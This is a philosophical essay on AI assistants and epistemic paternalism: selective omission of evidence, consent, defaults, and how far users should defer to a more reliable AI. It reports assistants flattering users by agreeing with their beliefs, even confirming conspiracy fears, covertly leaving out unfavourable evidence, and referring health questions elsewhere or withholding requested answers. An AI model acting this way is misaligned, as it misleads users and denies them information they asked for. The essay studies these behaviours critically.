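An assistant would meet all five if it argued that a supplement probably doesn't improve memory and left out the small favourable study because the user would overrate it. Breakey thinks this wrongs the user, mainly because people listening to an argument normally want to judge it on all the evidence they would consider relevant, so they haven't agreed to the omission. He proposes a "sunlight test", which a practice fails if it works only when the other person doesn't know about it. Anna is more convincing because she seems frank, and she would lose that advantage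 if Bob knew what she was doing.

His conditions allow ordinary selection. Anna doesn't manipulate Bob if she puts her strongest points first, skips a weak objection to save time, or, with no wish to win him over, leaves out a fact that would sidetrack the discussion. But limited time is a weaker excuse in long or repeated conversations, because at some point she could have mentioned the evidence. This applies to assistants more than to most speakers, because they can add a sentence with almost no effort and the user may return with a related question.

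The fifth condition excludes cases where the listener should expect a one-sided argument, as with a salesperson or a politician. Jurors should expect one too, because the court tells them that rules limit what lawyers may present. Most assistants sound like neutral advisers, so their users have no such warning. A developer could provide one by announcing that its assistant may leave out evidence that readers tend to misjudge. The omission would then no longer count as rational manipulation, and it might still work, just as the rules of evidence work although jurors know about them. So a developer can disclose a general policy of withholding evidence without defeating its purpose, even though disclosing a particular omission would defeat it. But after the announcement, users could no longer conclude that the assistant knew of no favourable study just because it mentioned none.

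McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, explains why such selection is hard to notice. He describes an "objective style", which sets out facts and arguments plainly and keeps the speaker's own position out of view. A historian can write in this style while choosing only the facts that flatter a favourite figure. Her readers may change their minds because of the reasons she gives, which is roughly what philosophers mean by rational persuasion, but she has still manipulated them. Conversely, a film of a factory farm may contain almost no explicit argument, yet viewers who come to think factory farming is wrong may be responding rationally to what they saw. McKenna concludes that a method can be impermissible even if it is likely to change people's minds rationally.

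The user who hears only about the 89 false alarms is in the same position as the historian's readers. It is reasonable for the user to feel calmer after hearing this, and the user can't tell from the reply's even tone that the assistant left out the rise from 1% to 9%.

### Five replies and three conditions

On Ahlstrom-Vij's definition, an act is epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, with the aim of improving their beliefs or understanding. The table applies these conditions to five things an assistant might do.

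| What the assistant does | Does it interfere with the user's inquiry? | Does it fail to consult them? | Is it meant to improve their beliefs or understanding? | Is it epistemic paternalism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a short answer because the user asked for one | No | No | No, it does as they asked | No |
| Omits its reasons because the user would misread them | Slightly, if they can get the reasons by asking; clearly, if they can't | Yes | Yes | Borderline if they can ask; otherwise yes |
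| Gives only the reasons that favour its conclusion | Yes, since they can't tell that anything is missing | Yes | Yes if it wants them to believe the truth; no if it wants to please them or sell them something | Only if the aim is a better belief |
| Withholds the answer so that the user must think | Yes, if they asked for the answer | Yes, unless they chose to work this way | Yes | Yes, unless they chose it |
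| Corrects something the user didn't ask about | Usually not, unless they were avoiding the subject or working it out alone | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

Giving a bare verdict that the user asked for isn't paternalistic. The clearest case of paternalism in the table is the assistant that withholds an answer to help the user think, which is close to the philosophical tutor that Koralus recommends to protect people's judgement. Pritchard would defend this kind of paternalism because he values understanding more than isolated true beliefs. But a user who wanted a figure and got a series of questions without being consulted has lost some control over their own inquiry.

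A reply that isn't paternalistic can also be worse than one that is. An assistant that gives one-sided reasons to sell a supplement isn't paternalistic, because it isn't trying to improve the user's beliefs, but it behaves worse than one that gives the same reasons to prevent a mistake.

The conditions work least well for unrequested corrections. If interfering means making inquiry harder, adding a true and relevant fact doesn't interfere, and Tsai's worry disappears. Stevens and Casey, in *Asking before Arguing?*, describe a way it could interfere. People can't choose their beliefs the way they choose whether to have an operation. If they understand an argument and find it convincing, their beliefs change whether or not they wanted them to. Most of their control comes earlier, when they choose what to read and whom to listen to. Stevens and Casey mention someone who refuses to hear evidence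 that a partner is unfaithful, because their country's laws make it impossible to leave the partner. An acquaintance who brings up the evidence anyway takes away the choice not to hear it.

Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, finds a different problem with trying to change people's political beliefs. He assumes that people keep many of these beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as staying close to family and friends, while seeing the beliefs as proof that they reason well. Ignoring the personal reasons when trying to change such a belief is insensitive. Mentioning them is uncivil, because it suggests that the person didn't reason their way to the belief, and working around them without saying so is manipulative. Marshall thinks that persuasion is often justified but that the persuader may still owe the other person something afterwards.

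Marshall's argument depends on how much personal reasons matter, and he admits that they may often be weak. Costello and colleagues' AI mostly ignored people's personal reasons for believing conspiracy theories and gave them facts. This was insensitive on Marshall's account, but it worked, which suggests that the evidence mattered more to these people than a stranger might have assumed.

### Asking first

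If users choose how much reasoning to see and the assistant does what they chose, none of the five replies is epistemic paternalism, because the users have been consulted. Consent may also remove the disrespect. Marshall distinguishes a consideration that removes disrespect from one that only outweighs it. Someone who lies to prevent a disaster may have done the right thing and still owe an apology, but someone who persuades you by underhand tricks owes you none if you agreed to this beforehand. Marshall adds that your consent must be rational and fully informed.

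Fully informed consent to hearing or not hearing a reason is difficult to get. Stevens and Casey reject a rule that people should always ask before arguing, because asking also influences people. Someone who asks "may I tell you why I think your partner is unfaithful?" has already revealed most of what they wanted permission to say. Stories, opinions and explanations change beliefs too, so the rule would require permission for all communication, including the request for permission. They conclude that arguments usually have a kind of permission built in, though some cases still call for consent. They also point out that openly presenting something as a reason helps protect listeners, because they notice that someone is trying to persuade them.

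The same difficulty limits what an assistant can ask. "Do you want to know how far this result has raised your risk?" reveals that the risk has gone up. "Do you want the short version or the full explanation?" reveals nothing about the result, but the user has to choose without knowing what the short version would leave out. This matters most for someone like Daphne, the woman in Bullock's example who didn't want to learn her genetic test result, because even a careful question could reveal it. For most users a partial description is enough, such as "the full version includes something about your own risk".

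People also make these choices well before they matter. A user might switch on short answers while planning a holiday and get "about 9%" months later when they ask about the test. They agreed to brevity, but it would be a stretch to say they agreed not to hear that their risk had risen ninefold. An assistant could respect both the setting and the user by treating "short" as permission to leave out the working, but not information that would change the user's mind. Here, answering "about 9%, up from 1%" would add only three words.

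Even a user who asks for more reasons may misunderstand what they will get. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports research in which citations increased people's trust in an AI's answers even when the citations were random. A user who turns on sources for protection may therefore trust the assistant more without checking anything. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most participants never opened a source.

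Users who never open the settings get the developer's default without being consulted. Clark and colleagues collected 128 sets of instructions that people had written for ChatGPT or Claude and shared on Reddit. About 92% dealt with at least one of ten problems in how the assistant delivers knowledge, such as hedging, flattery or missing sources. The most common approach was to list unwanted default behaviours and forbid them, as in "Skip disclaimers about your expertise level". The sample includes only people who cared enough to write instructions and post them. Everyone else isn't necessarily content with the defaults, because many users may not know that they can change anything.

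An assistant must have some default, so the better test is how easily a user can leave it. A user who gets a short answer can ask why. One who gets a tutor's questions can ask for the answer, though this only helps if the assistant then gives it. But a user who gets one-sided reasons can't easily ask for the others, because nothing in the reply suggests they exist.

A user's choice can also be free and well informed but still be shaped partly by the product. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who got a wrong answer were much less likely to expect to ask a follow-up question if the answer came with an explanation. So the form of one reply can make people less inclined to ask for another. Over months, someone might lose the habit of asking why and then sincerely choose answers without reasons. Every preference has some history, as people's tastes in newspapers depend on the ones they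 grew up with, so the test seems to be whether the person would keep the preference after learning how they came to have it. An assistant can't find that out by asking what they want today.

A student who turns on a mode that withholds answers, then demands the answer the night before a deadline, has expressed two conflicting wishes. The assistant can refuse, following the choice the student made with more thought, or give in to what the student wants now. Asking again won't help, since the student will repeat the demand.

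### What people ask for and how they rate it

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often people hand their judgement to an assistant in real conversations. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the team used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A single conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so the team mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm.

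Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorting value judgements or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. When moderate cases were included, the rates were about 8% for conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health, and under 1% for software, which made up about 40% of use. Signs of actual harm were much rarer. In 0.048% of conversations people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret something a week later may not go back and tell the assistant.

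The users had generally asked for what they got. They wanted to know whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulative, or what to write, and they seldom pushed back. The assistant rarely invented falsehoods and more often agreed with what the user already believed. In the worst cases, it replied "CONFIRMED" to people who thought a conspiracy was watching them. If giving unwanted reasons is wrong because it goes against a person's will, an unrequested correction would have wronged these users to some extent, since they were looking for agreement. But it would also have been much better than what they got. So the will-based account may correctly identify one wrong, but an assistant has to consider other things too.

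Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, for all three kinds of harm. The share was also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where there were signs, often including regret, that users had accepted a value judgement or taken an action that wasn't really their own. This pattern suggests that ratings reflect the harm users notice. Someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to mark the conversation down for it. Likewise, users don't mark down a reply for leaving out a fact when they don't know it was left out.

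People rated whole conversations, and there is no way to know how they would have rated a different reply. The people who leave ratings may also be unusual. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a robust human wish to defer, which a defender of bare verdicts would say deserves respect. They also found that the potential for disempowerment became more common in rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. People may have become more comfortable seeking advice as they got used to Claude, in which case the product shaped their preferences. Different people may also have started leaving ratings, and the two explanations can't be separated using these data.

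Ratings matter because companies train assistants partly on what people like, using scores from a preference model, a program trained to predict which replies people will prefer. The researchers had a Claude model write 3,600 sample conversations in which an assistant might take over someone's judgement, and kept the 360 where this was most likely. They then generated 32 replies to each and had one of Anthropic's preference models choose among them. Its choices were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. So this model didn't reduce the problem, but it also didn't make it worse, as the raw ratings might have suggested it would.

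The measure they used is also biased. When a user asked for a moral verdict, their grader counted a direct answer as disempowering, but not a refusal, a question back or a request for consent. But under the three conditions, refusing to answer so that the user will think for themselves is paternalism, and an assistant trained to do well on this measure would learn to do it more. The grader also sometimes distinguished between two replies with identical advice because one had added something like "but you know best", which may be polite but doesn't give the user anything more to judge with.

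Sharma and colleagues don't claim that deference is bad in itself. They cite children who follow their parents and adults who willingly put themselves under someone's authority, and say the danger is greater without informed consent. They also make an exception for people in acute crisis, for whom they think safety should come before empowerment. That exception is easy to accept, but it is based on people's welfare, not the quality of their beliefs.

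### What developers keep for themselves

Developers now publish documents that set out how their models should behave. These help determine what users get by default, since companies often generate training examples from them, as Sharma and colleagues note. Clark and colleagues examined what OpenAI and Anthropic had published by early 2025. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec said the assistant should describe significant views fairly on topics with multiple perspectives, express uncertainty where appropriate, and not change its stance solely to agree with the user. It also said that refusals should usually take no more than a sentence, so a user whose request was refused could expect little explanation. Anthropic's documents warned against seeking the user's approval at the expense of good performance, but in Clark and colleagues' reading they didn't describe which principles about knowledge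 the company had trained into Claude. Both companies have since published newer texts, including an October 2025 Model Spec and a January 2026 constitution for Claude.

The rule against agreeing just to please limits what a user can consent to. A user can choose a short answer, a long one or one with sources, but can't choose to have the assistant endorse whatever they believe. This is hard to call paternalism, because an assistant that declines to say something it takes to be false doesn't stop the user from believing it or looking for support elsewhere.

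Both companies let users write instructions in ordinary language, but Clark and colleagues found no specific controls for citations, uncertainty or the range of views, and no way to check whether the assistant had followed an instruction. They propose four changes to the interface:

- Settings for such preferences, which carry over between conversations.
- Marks on each reply that show how the settings affected it.
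- Suggested settings based on how the person has used the assistant.
- Guidance on what each choice would gain and lose.

They represent what a user wants as a profile with three parts, *E*ᵤ = ⟨*r*, *p*, *t*⟩. The number *r* runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means avoiding false statements above all and 1 means covering as much as possible. The ranking *p* orders the ways of presenting an answer, and *t* lists the aids the user wants for judging reliability, such as citations. The system has its own profile, *E*ₛ, and the two are misaligned when the distance between them exceeds some threshold. The formula describes the problem without solving it, but it shows how consent could apply to the memory study. A user who sets *r* near 1 has asked to hear about weak evidence and accepted the risk of misreading it. Neither the user nor the developer could easily say what a setting of 0.4 would mean for this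 study.

The marks on each reply would help with uninformed choices, since a note such as "shortened at your request" reminds people that there is more. The suggested settings are more troubling, because an assistant that offers to stop giving reasons when someone always skips them may turn a habit it helped to form into a standing choice.

Clark and colleagues also let the company decide whether a language model is the right tool for a question. Users should ideally judge this themselves, but few know enough to do so. Clark and colleagues argue that providers can do it for them "with minimal infringement on user agency" by passing the question to another tool or sending the user to another source. This is harmless when the assistant uses a calculator for a division, but less so when it refers the user elsewhere instead of answering. The models that Alnasser and colleagues tested often referred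 people elsewhere on health questions. If an assistant sends a user to a doctor instead of giving them the count, the user loses a reason they could have checked.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research look ahead to AI systems that investigate questions and pass on knowledge with little supervision. They want these systems to support people's reasoning without replacing it. For example, instead of offering to turn someone's notes into a finished essay, an assistant might ask what they think of the structure, "if the user so wishes". If the user has chosen this, the question is no more paternalistic than a short answer given on request. But they also point out that satisfying one's curiosity now can undermine one's understanding later, and suggest that designers could give priority to the long-term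 good. If the user disagrees with that priority, the assistant can't both follow the user's wishes and put the long-term good first.

They acknowledge the conflict when discussing a user who wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat. A full and uncritical account would satisfy the user but might lend the theory credibility. A nudge towards other views might seem irrelevant or pedantic to the same user, which is close to Tsai's complaint. They tentatively propose a fixed minimum for all systems, such as refusing to produce content that incites violence or clearly endangers public health. Above that minimum, the assistant would add the wider context by default and leave control with the user.

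Much of the fixed minimum protects other people, so it isn't paternalism towards the user. The added context is closer to paternalism because it corrects the user unasked, but the user can see, dispute or skip it, and presumably turn it off. The added context therefore passes Breakey's sunlight test. An account of the theory shortened without telling the user would not pass.

Marchal and colleagues also think developers shouldn't set such norms alone, and suggest that experts, educators and community representatives help decide what counts as a trustworthy system. This would make the defaults more legitimate, and people could find out what they were. But it wouldn't amount to asking the user, since someone who disagreed with the outcome would still get unwanted context until they found the setting.

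## How much weight should a user give an AI that is far more reliable?

A user who has chosen how much explanation to see still has to decide what to believe when the assistant contradicts them. The user who was sure the figure was 90% has their own reasoning about the test, but now also knows that a source with a much better record puts it at 9%. They could let the assistant's figure replace their reasoning, which is preemption. Or they could weigh it as one strong reason alongside their own, which philosophers call the total evidence view. If preemption is right, giving users reasons looks less useful, since the reasons might lead them to reject an answer they ought to accept.

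### Following an authority for your own reasons

Epistemologists took the idea of preemption from the philosophy of law. Joseph Raz asked when people are justified in obeying an authority instead of deciding for themselves. According to his normal justification thesis, an authority is normally legitimate when people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by acting on those reasons directly. For example, someone with a weak heart who wants to exercise safely will probably do better by keeping to a cardiologist's limit than by judging each run for themselves. Raz adds that the directive has to replace the person's own weighing of the reasons. A runner who reweighs the limit against other considerations on every hill loses most of the benefit of the cardiologist's advice.

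Linda Zagzebski applied this to belief in a 2012 book. She argued that I am justified in taking a belief on someone's authority if I judge, using my faculties as best I can, that I am more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by believing what they do than by working it out myself. The fact that they believe it then "replaces my other reasons" for believing it and isn't just added to them. She thinks people can keep their own reasons in mind but should stop basing the belief on them.

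In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren agrees with much of this but points out a difference between law and belief. A law that tells everyone to drive on the left gives drivers a new reason to do so. An expert who tells you a drug is safe can only pass on the support of good reasons they already have. So a person who believes on authority needs grounds for thinking that the authority has good reasons, even if they never learn what those are.

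The fact that an AI is more reliable than its user is therefore not enough to justify deferring to it. Keren imagines Al, who knows he is very likely to get a question wrong, and Sue, a second-year student who is only slightly less likely to. Al would improve his chances by believing Sue, but her slight advantage would not explain how he knew the answer. Zagzebski also notes that her condition needs qualification in such cases. An AI assistant could be in Sue's position on a question that nobody can answer well, such as next year's exchange rate.

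### The track record

Zagzebski's main argument for preemption also comes from Raz. He imagines someone deciding whether to sell some shares with advice from a financial expert. They know only that the expert is right more often than they are. If they always follow her advice, they will make mistakes as rarely as she does, but if they give it extra weight and still sometimes go with their own judgement, they will make more.

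Suppose a user answers 60 in 100 yes/no questions correctly, an AI answers 90 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 58 questions and disagree on 42, and the AI will be right on 36 of those 42. If the user sticks to their own answer in a random third of the disagreements, they gain two correct answers and lose twelve. They end up with 80 right, instead of the 90 they would get by always following the AI.

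Keren objects that someone forming a belief, unlike someone selling shares, can suspend judgement. If the user does so on all 42 disagreements, they keep 54 true beliefs and only four false ones, so about 7% of their beliefs are false instead of 10%. Zagzebski's goal was to gain truths and also avoid errors, and the user has now done better than the AI at avoiding errors.

Croce, in *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, gives two replies. One is Zagzebski's own: the authority can suspend judgement too, and the user should follow it when it does. An assistant can do this by saying that it doesn't know. The other is that a user who suspends judgement misses out on many true beliefs. In the example the user gives up 36 true beliefs to avoid six false ones, which is worthwhile only if avoiding a falsehood matters more than six times as much as gaining a truth. Croce assumes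 that the two matter equally and so prefers preemption. Someone deciding about surgery might well care that much more about not being wrong, although they would then do better to get a second opinion than to suspend judgement.

Keren himself accepts preemption, but he bases it on trust. If you trust a babysitter, you don't install cameras as a precaution. In the same way, he argues, if you trust someone to tell you the truth, you don't weigh all the evidence yourself as a precaution. In *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, Jäger (2022) replies that this shows what a trusting person does, not whether they ought to trust that far. Trust also comes in degrees, and parents can do without cameras and still phone once during the evening. Keren's argument is also weaker for an AI, because it starts from one person inviting another's trust, and an AI's verdicts, for the reasons given earlier,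 look more like instrument readings than promises.

### Keeping your own reasons

A user may have reasons that a more reliable authority hasn't considered, but the track-record argument treats the user's reasons as a worse version of the authority's. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight. After careful calculation, he decided to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and walked off to his plane when Bocheński asked why. Bocheński eventually obeyed. He may have been right to, but he couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered and rejected his reasons or had never thought of them.

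Katherine Dormandy, whose argument Jäger also sets out, looks at cases where the person and the authority agree. Preemption requires the person to drop their own reasons even then, but two reasons usually support a conclusion better than one. In the invented example, the AI's answer is right 90% of the time overall and 93% of the time when the user has independently reached the same answer (54 of 58). A user who discards their own reasons should be only 90% confident, so they lose three percentage points and gain nothing. They also have no other support for the belief if the AI later turns out to be unreliable.

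Defenders of preemption answer that this counts some evidence twice, because the user can't add a reason as new evidence if the AI already used it to reach its verdict. The three points depend on the two parties' mistakes being unrelated, which is often untrue when both work from the same facts. Jäger isn't persuaded, because when you learn that an authority holds a belief partly for your reason, you also learn that your reason is a good one.

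Croce compares two cases. In the first, you think you can see a red cardinal in a tree, and a passing ornithologist confirms it. She has seen everything you have and more, so your glimpse adds nothing to her word. In the second, you have lost your glasses and identify the bird by its song. Your sister, who knows nothing about birdsong, looks up and says it is a red cardinal. She is better placed than you are, but you have evidence she lacks, and it would be irrational to drop that evidence. Croce concludes that preemption is right only when you disagree with the authority, or when you agree and can suppose that its reasons include yours.

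The second half of that rule seems right, but the first half is doubtful. Whether the authority has your evidence matters just as much when you disagree with it. Take the user whose symptoms raise the chance of illness after a positive test from 9% to about 53%. If they haven't mentioned the symptoms, they have good grounds to doubt the assistant's figure, and they shouldn't dismiss those grounds because the assistant is usually right. Croce would say that if an authority turns out to be wrong, we should reconsider whether it is an authority. But the assistant may be excellent at these calculations and merely lack a fact.

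Jäger proposes an alternative, the Socratic approach, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). On this approach, a good authority helps people put their own reasons in the right place among the reasons for and against a view, rather than just giving them beliefs to adopt. Teachers mostly work like this. They want pupils to see where they went wrong and where they were right, not to swap their reasons for "the teacher said so". An authority of this kind may not know the answer, as Plato's Socrates often claimed not to.

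The test result shows the difference. In the count of 1,000 people, ten are ill and nine of those ten test positive. The user can see that this is their 90%, and why it doesn't answer the question they asked. A user who simply preempts also ends up believing 9%, but still can't account for the 90%.

The Socratic approach suits people who want to understand something. Croce gives the example of a cook who thinks that tuna tartare goes in the oven. A chef who only says "don't cook it" corrects the belief, but the cook wants to learn the recipe, and so needs to hear that the fish is served raw and how to cut and dress it. Croce therefore accepts Socratic authorities as one kind of authority, but he thinks preemption can have a place in understanding too. In another example, a child believes that fish come to the surface to breathe once a day, at night, when nobody can catch them. His grandmother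 gives him a more reasonable explanation, and Croce thinks it is rational for the child to let her understanding replace his own, though she still explains the matter to him rather than only telling him he is wrong.

The Socratic approach also only works if the user already has some relevant reasons, and the user with the CT scan has no views about the texture of a pancreas.

### Authorities that don't deserve it

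Jäger also reports a more worrying problem, raised by Jennifer Lackey. Someone who grows up among white supremacists, or under a misguided religious leader, will choose authorities by the standards they learned there. They may conscientiously judge that the leader is more likely than they are to know the truth. If they then set aside their own reasons, they have no way left to discover that they chose badly.

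Jäger thinks this is a problem only for accounts on which seeming to be an authority is enough to be one. If an authority must actually be in a better position, the leader never was one, and preemption doesn't apply to him. Jäger concedes that this doesn't help the follower in practice, because the follower can't tell a real authority from an apparent one.

In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann offer a limited version of preemption. They rely on the idea of an undercutting defeater, which is information that removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. If you learn that your bathroom scales are broken, you lose your reason for thinking that you weigh 70 kilos, though you may still weigh that. They argue that learning what an authority believes has a similar effect, because it gives you reason to think that someone has evaluated your evidence better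 than you did, so you should stop relying directly on that evidence. This holds only if you have no information from outside the subject that counts against the authority.

Jäger lists the kinds of outside information that Thomas Grundmann has in mind: other authorities disagree, the authority has made a logical mistake, or its claim conflicts with what is known in other fields. A patient needs no medical training to notice any of these. Strangeness alone is not on the list, and *Preemptive Authority* argues that laypeople can't reject an expert judgement just because it is outrageous, since some outrageous judgements are true. By this argument, a user who is sure the answer is 90% can't reject "about 9%" just because it looks outrageous.

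This solution may not work in a thoroughly corrupt community, which could have no dissenting authorities to hear and a leader whose claims are perfectly consistent. Jäger also questions how the account treats ordinary observation. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and you look up on a clear night and see nothing. Constantin and Grundmann say that the question is then outside the astronomer's area of authority, because looking is at least as good a method as hers. Jäger replies that she would then lose her authority over you even if you did see the comet, which is odd, since you would have just confirmed her prediction. This may be less odd than he thinks, because you can judge whether a comet is visible tonight as well as an astronomer can without her losing her general authority on comets.

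A user who receives only a verdict from an AI, such as a single figure, can still compare it with other sources but has almost no chance of spotting a logical mistake, because such mistakes show up in explanations. So even a defender of limited preemption has a reason to want the AI to give its reasons, since they may help the user see when to stop deferring.

### Can an AI be an authority?

Philosophers disagree about whether these ideas apply to machines. Rico Hauswald has argued that some AI systems may qualify as artificial epistemic authorities. Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025) says that Hauswald wants to revise the standard view of authority so that language models can count. Mizrahi rejects this, arguing that something that can't take responsibility or be held accountable can't be an epistemic authority. Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro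 Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a recent thesis, criticises the practice of reshaping concepts such as testimony to fit AI, and argues that it does little to help with the important questions.

Mizrahi's point is more relevant to whether an AI can give its word than to how much weight a user should give its output. The track-record argument applies to any source that is right more often than the user, which could include a barometer. So a reader who thinks "authority" is the wrong word for an assistant still has to decide what to do when the assistant contradicts them.

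Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems could be authorities and asks whether their users should preempt. He sees the attraction, since in narrow fields an AI may be more accurate than any human expert and doesn't get tired. But he thinks the usual objections are worse for AI:

- Users who know that a system is usually right may assume that it has already considered their own reasons, so they drop those reasons too readily.
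- Systems that shape what people see can reinforce their own standing in ways that users don't notice. They also lack signs of failure such as hesitation or self-doubt.
- A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained output has lost one set of grounds and received nothing in exchange.

The last two objections fit an image classifier better than a conversational assistant, which can say that it is unsure and give reasons. But the assistant may not sound unsure when it is likely to be wrong, and a fluent explanation can make a user less inclined to ask further questions. Lange's first objection applies to both, and more strongly as their record improves.

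Lange therefore defends a total evidence view, on which the AI's output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. In practice he recommends that people defer to a system of proven reliability unless one of four conditions holds:

1. Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
2. Undermined reliability: there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same errors.
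3. Conflicting authority: a human or AI source of comparable reliability disagrees.
4. Novel evidence: the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Using a scan reader on a child would meet the first condition if its developers had tested it only on adults. If a radiologist with a similar record saw nothing wrong, that would meet the third, and symptoms the user had not disclosed would meet the fourth.

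Set out like this, Lange's view is closer to limited preemption than its name suggests. When none of the conditions holds, the user defers, and their own reasons seem to play no part in the result. Constantin and Grundmann could accept the first three conditions almost as they stand, since a patient can recognise each of them without knowing any medicine. In the fourth, Lange gives the user's own evidence on the subject a role, and this condition is the hardest to apply. To know whether the AI considered their symptoms, the user has to know something about how it reached its figure. They can't learn this from "about 9%" alone, but they can from a reply that includes the assumption that ten people in 1,000 have the illness, at least if they realise that people with symptoms are more likely to be ill.

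A user who finds such a gap can overrule the AI, but Lange suggests that they can also give it the missing information and ask again, which Bocheński did not manage to do with his instructor. Asking again is usually better, because the user may be right that the symptoms matter without knowing how much.

Lange claims that people who watch for the four conditions also stay involved and so keep their skills. He adds a reason to keep humans in control that doesn't depend on ethics, which is that somebody has to notice when the conditions hold. He reports no measurements, and people who almost always defer may not stay alert for the rare exception. He accepts that his standards are demanding and that few current systems meet them. In his view, the closest are narrow medical-imaging tools that have undergone rigorous clinical validation and that clinicians can second-guess.

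### What it costs to overrule a better judge

Lange doesn't say how much weight the AI's output deserves, but in simple cases we can calculate it with Bayes's rule. If an AI is right on 90% of questions like the user's, the odds in favour of its answer are 9 to 1. To reject that answer, the user should have evidence that the AI hasn't used and that is more than nine times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the evidence has to be more than 99 times as likely.

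Few users will work this out for each answer, so it helps to look at a habit of overruling. The following model is an illustration and its numbers are invented. On yes/no questions an AI is right with probability *a*. It gives its reasons, and after reading them the user overrules it in a share *h* of its errors and a share *f* of its correct answers. Because there are only two answers, overruling an error always produces the right one. The user's accuracy is then

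a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The first part is the correct answers that the user leaves alone, and the second is the errors that they fix. Compared with always accepting the AI's answer, the user gains (1 − a)h and loses af, so overruling raises accuracy only if

h/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct. The left-hand side measures how well the user can distinguish the AI's errors from its correct answers, and it corresponds to the strength of evidence in Bayes's rule. The track-record argument is the special case in which the user can't tell the two apart at all. In that case *h* equals *f*, and overruling an AI that is right more than half the time never helps.

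Now suppose the reasons are useful enough that the user catches half of the AI's errors (*h* = 0.5) and rejects only one in twenty of its correct answers (*f* = 0.05), so *h/f* is 10.

| AI's accuracy | Errors fixed per 1,000 questions | Correct answers spoiled per 1,000 | User's accuracy | *h/f* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 86% | 4 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90.5% | 9 |
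| 95% | 25 | 47.5 | 92.75% | 19 |
| 99% | 5 | 49.5 | 94.55% | 99 |

The same user, with the same skill at spotting mistakes, does better than an AI that is right 90% of the time but much worse than one that is right 99% of the time. The user stops improving on the AI once it is right ten times in eleven, or about 91% of the time. As the AI improves, the user has fewer errors to catch but wrongly rejects about as many correct answers. Even with a perfect AI, this user would be right only 95% of the time.

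To break even with an AI that is right 99% of the time, a user who catches half of its errors can reject no more than about one in 200 of its correct answers. People may be much worse than this at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even assuming that they reject wrong answers 10 times as often as correct ones is generous, since participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment rejected Theta's correct answers about as often as its wrong ones, though on questions chosen to be hard.

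### What the model leaves out

An AI's reliability varies from question to question, but the model uses only the average. For example, an AI that is always right on 95% of questions and right 80% of the time on the rest has an average of 99%, so according to the table, users should never overrule it. But a user who knew which questions were hard, and overruled it only on those, would raise their accuracy there from 80% to 86% and their overall accuracy to 99.3%. Lange's condition about domain mismatch is a rough way to find the hard questions. An assistant could do better by stating how often it is right on questions like the user's, if its estimates are accurate.

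The user may also know something about their own case that the assistant doesn't. An assistant that is right about 99% of people who test positive may be wrong about most of those who have symptoms and haven't said so. The 99% average includes all the users with nothing to add, so it is a poor guide for a user with undisclosed symptoms. This user's *h/f* could be far above 99, because their reason for doubting the answer is the fact that makes it wrong. They would still gain most by telling the assistant about the symptoms, but the model leaves out this option because it includes only accepting or overruling the answer.

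Another group read the reasons and accept the answer anyway. For them *h* and *f* are both zero, so they are exactly as accurate as the AI. They may read because they want to explain the result to their family, or to know what would change it. Preemption allows this, since Zagzebski asks people to stop relying on their own reasons, not to avoid hearing anyone else's. But Jäger doubts that people can keep regarding a reason as good without letting it influence what they believe, so some who set out only to read may end up overruling the AI.

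The model also counts every mistake equally. A user might reasonably accept somewhat lower accuracy to catch the errors that would harm them most, such as a missed cancer, though they would need to be able to recognise those errors.

These omissions matter most for particular users and questions. Across questions in general, the result still holds. If people don't get better at telling an AI's errors from its correct answers, the case for letting them overrule it for the sake of accuracy weakens as the AI improves. A developer might conclude that a very reliable assistant should not give its reasons, since they could lead users to overrule it.

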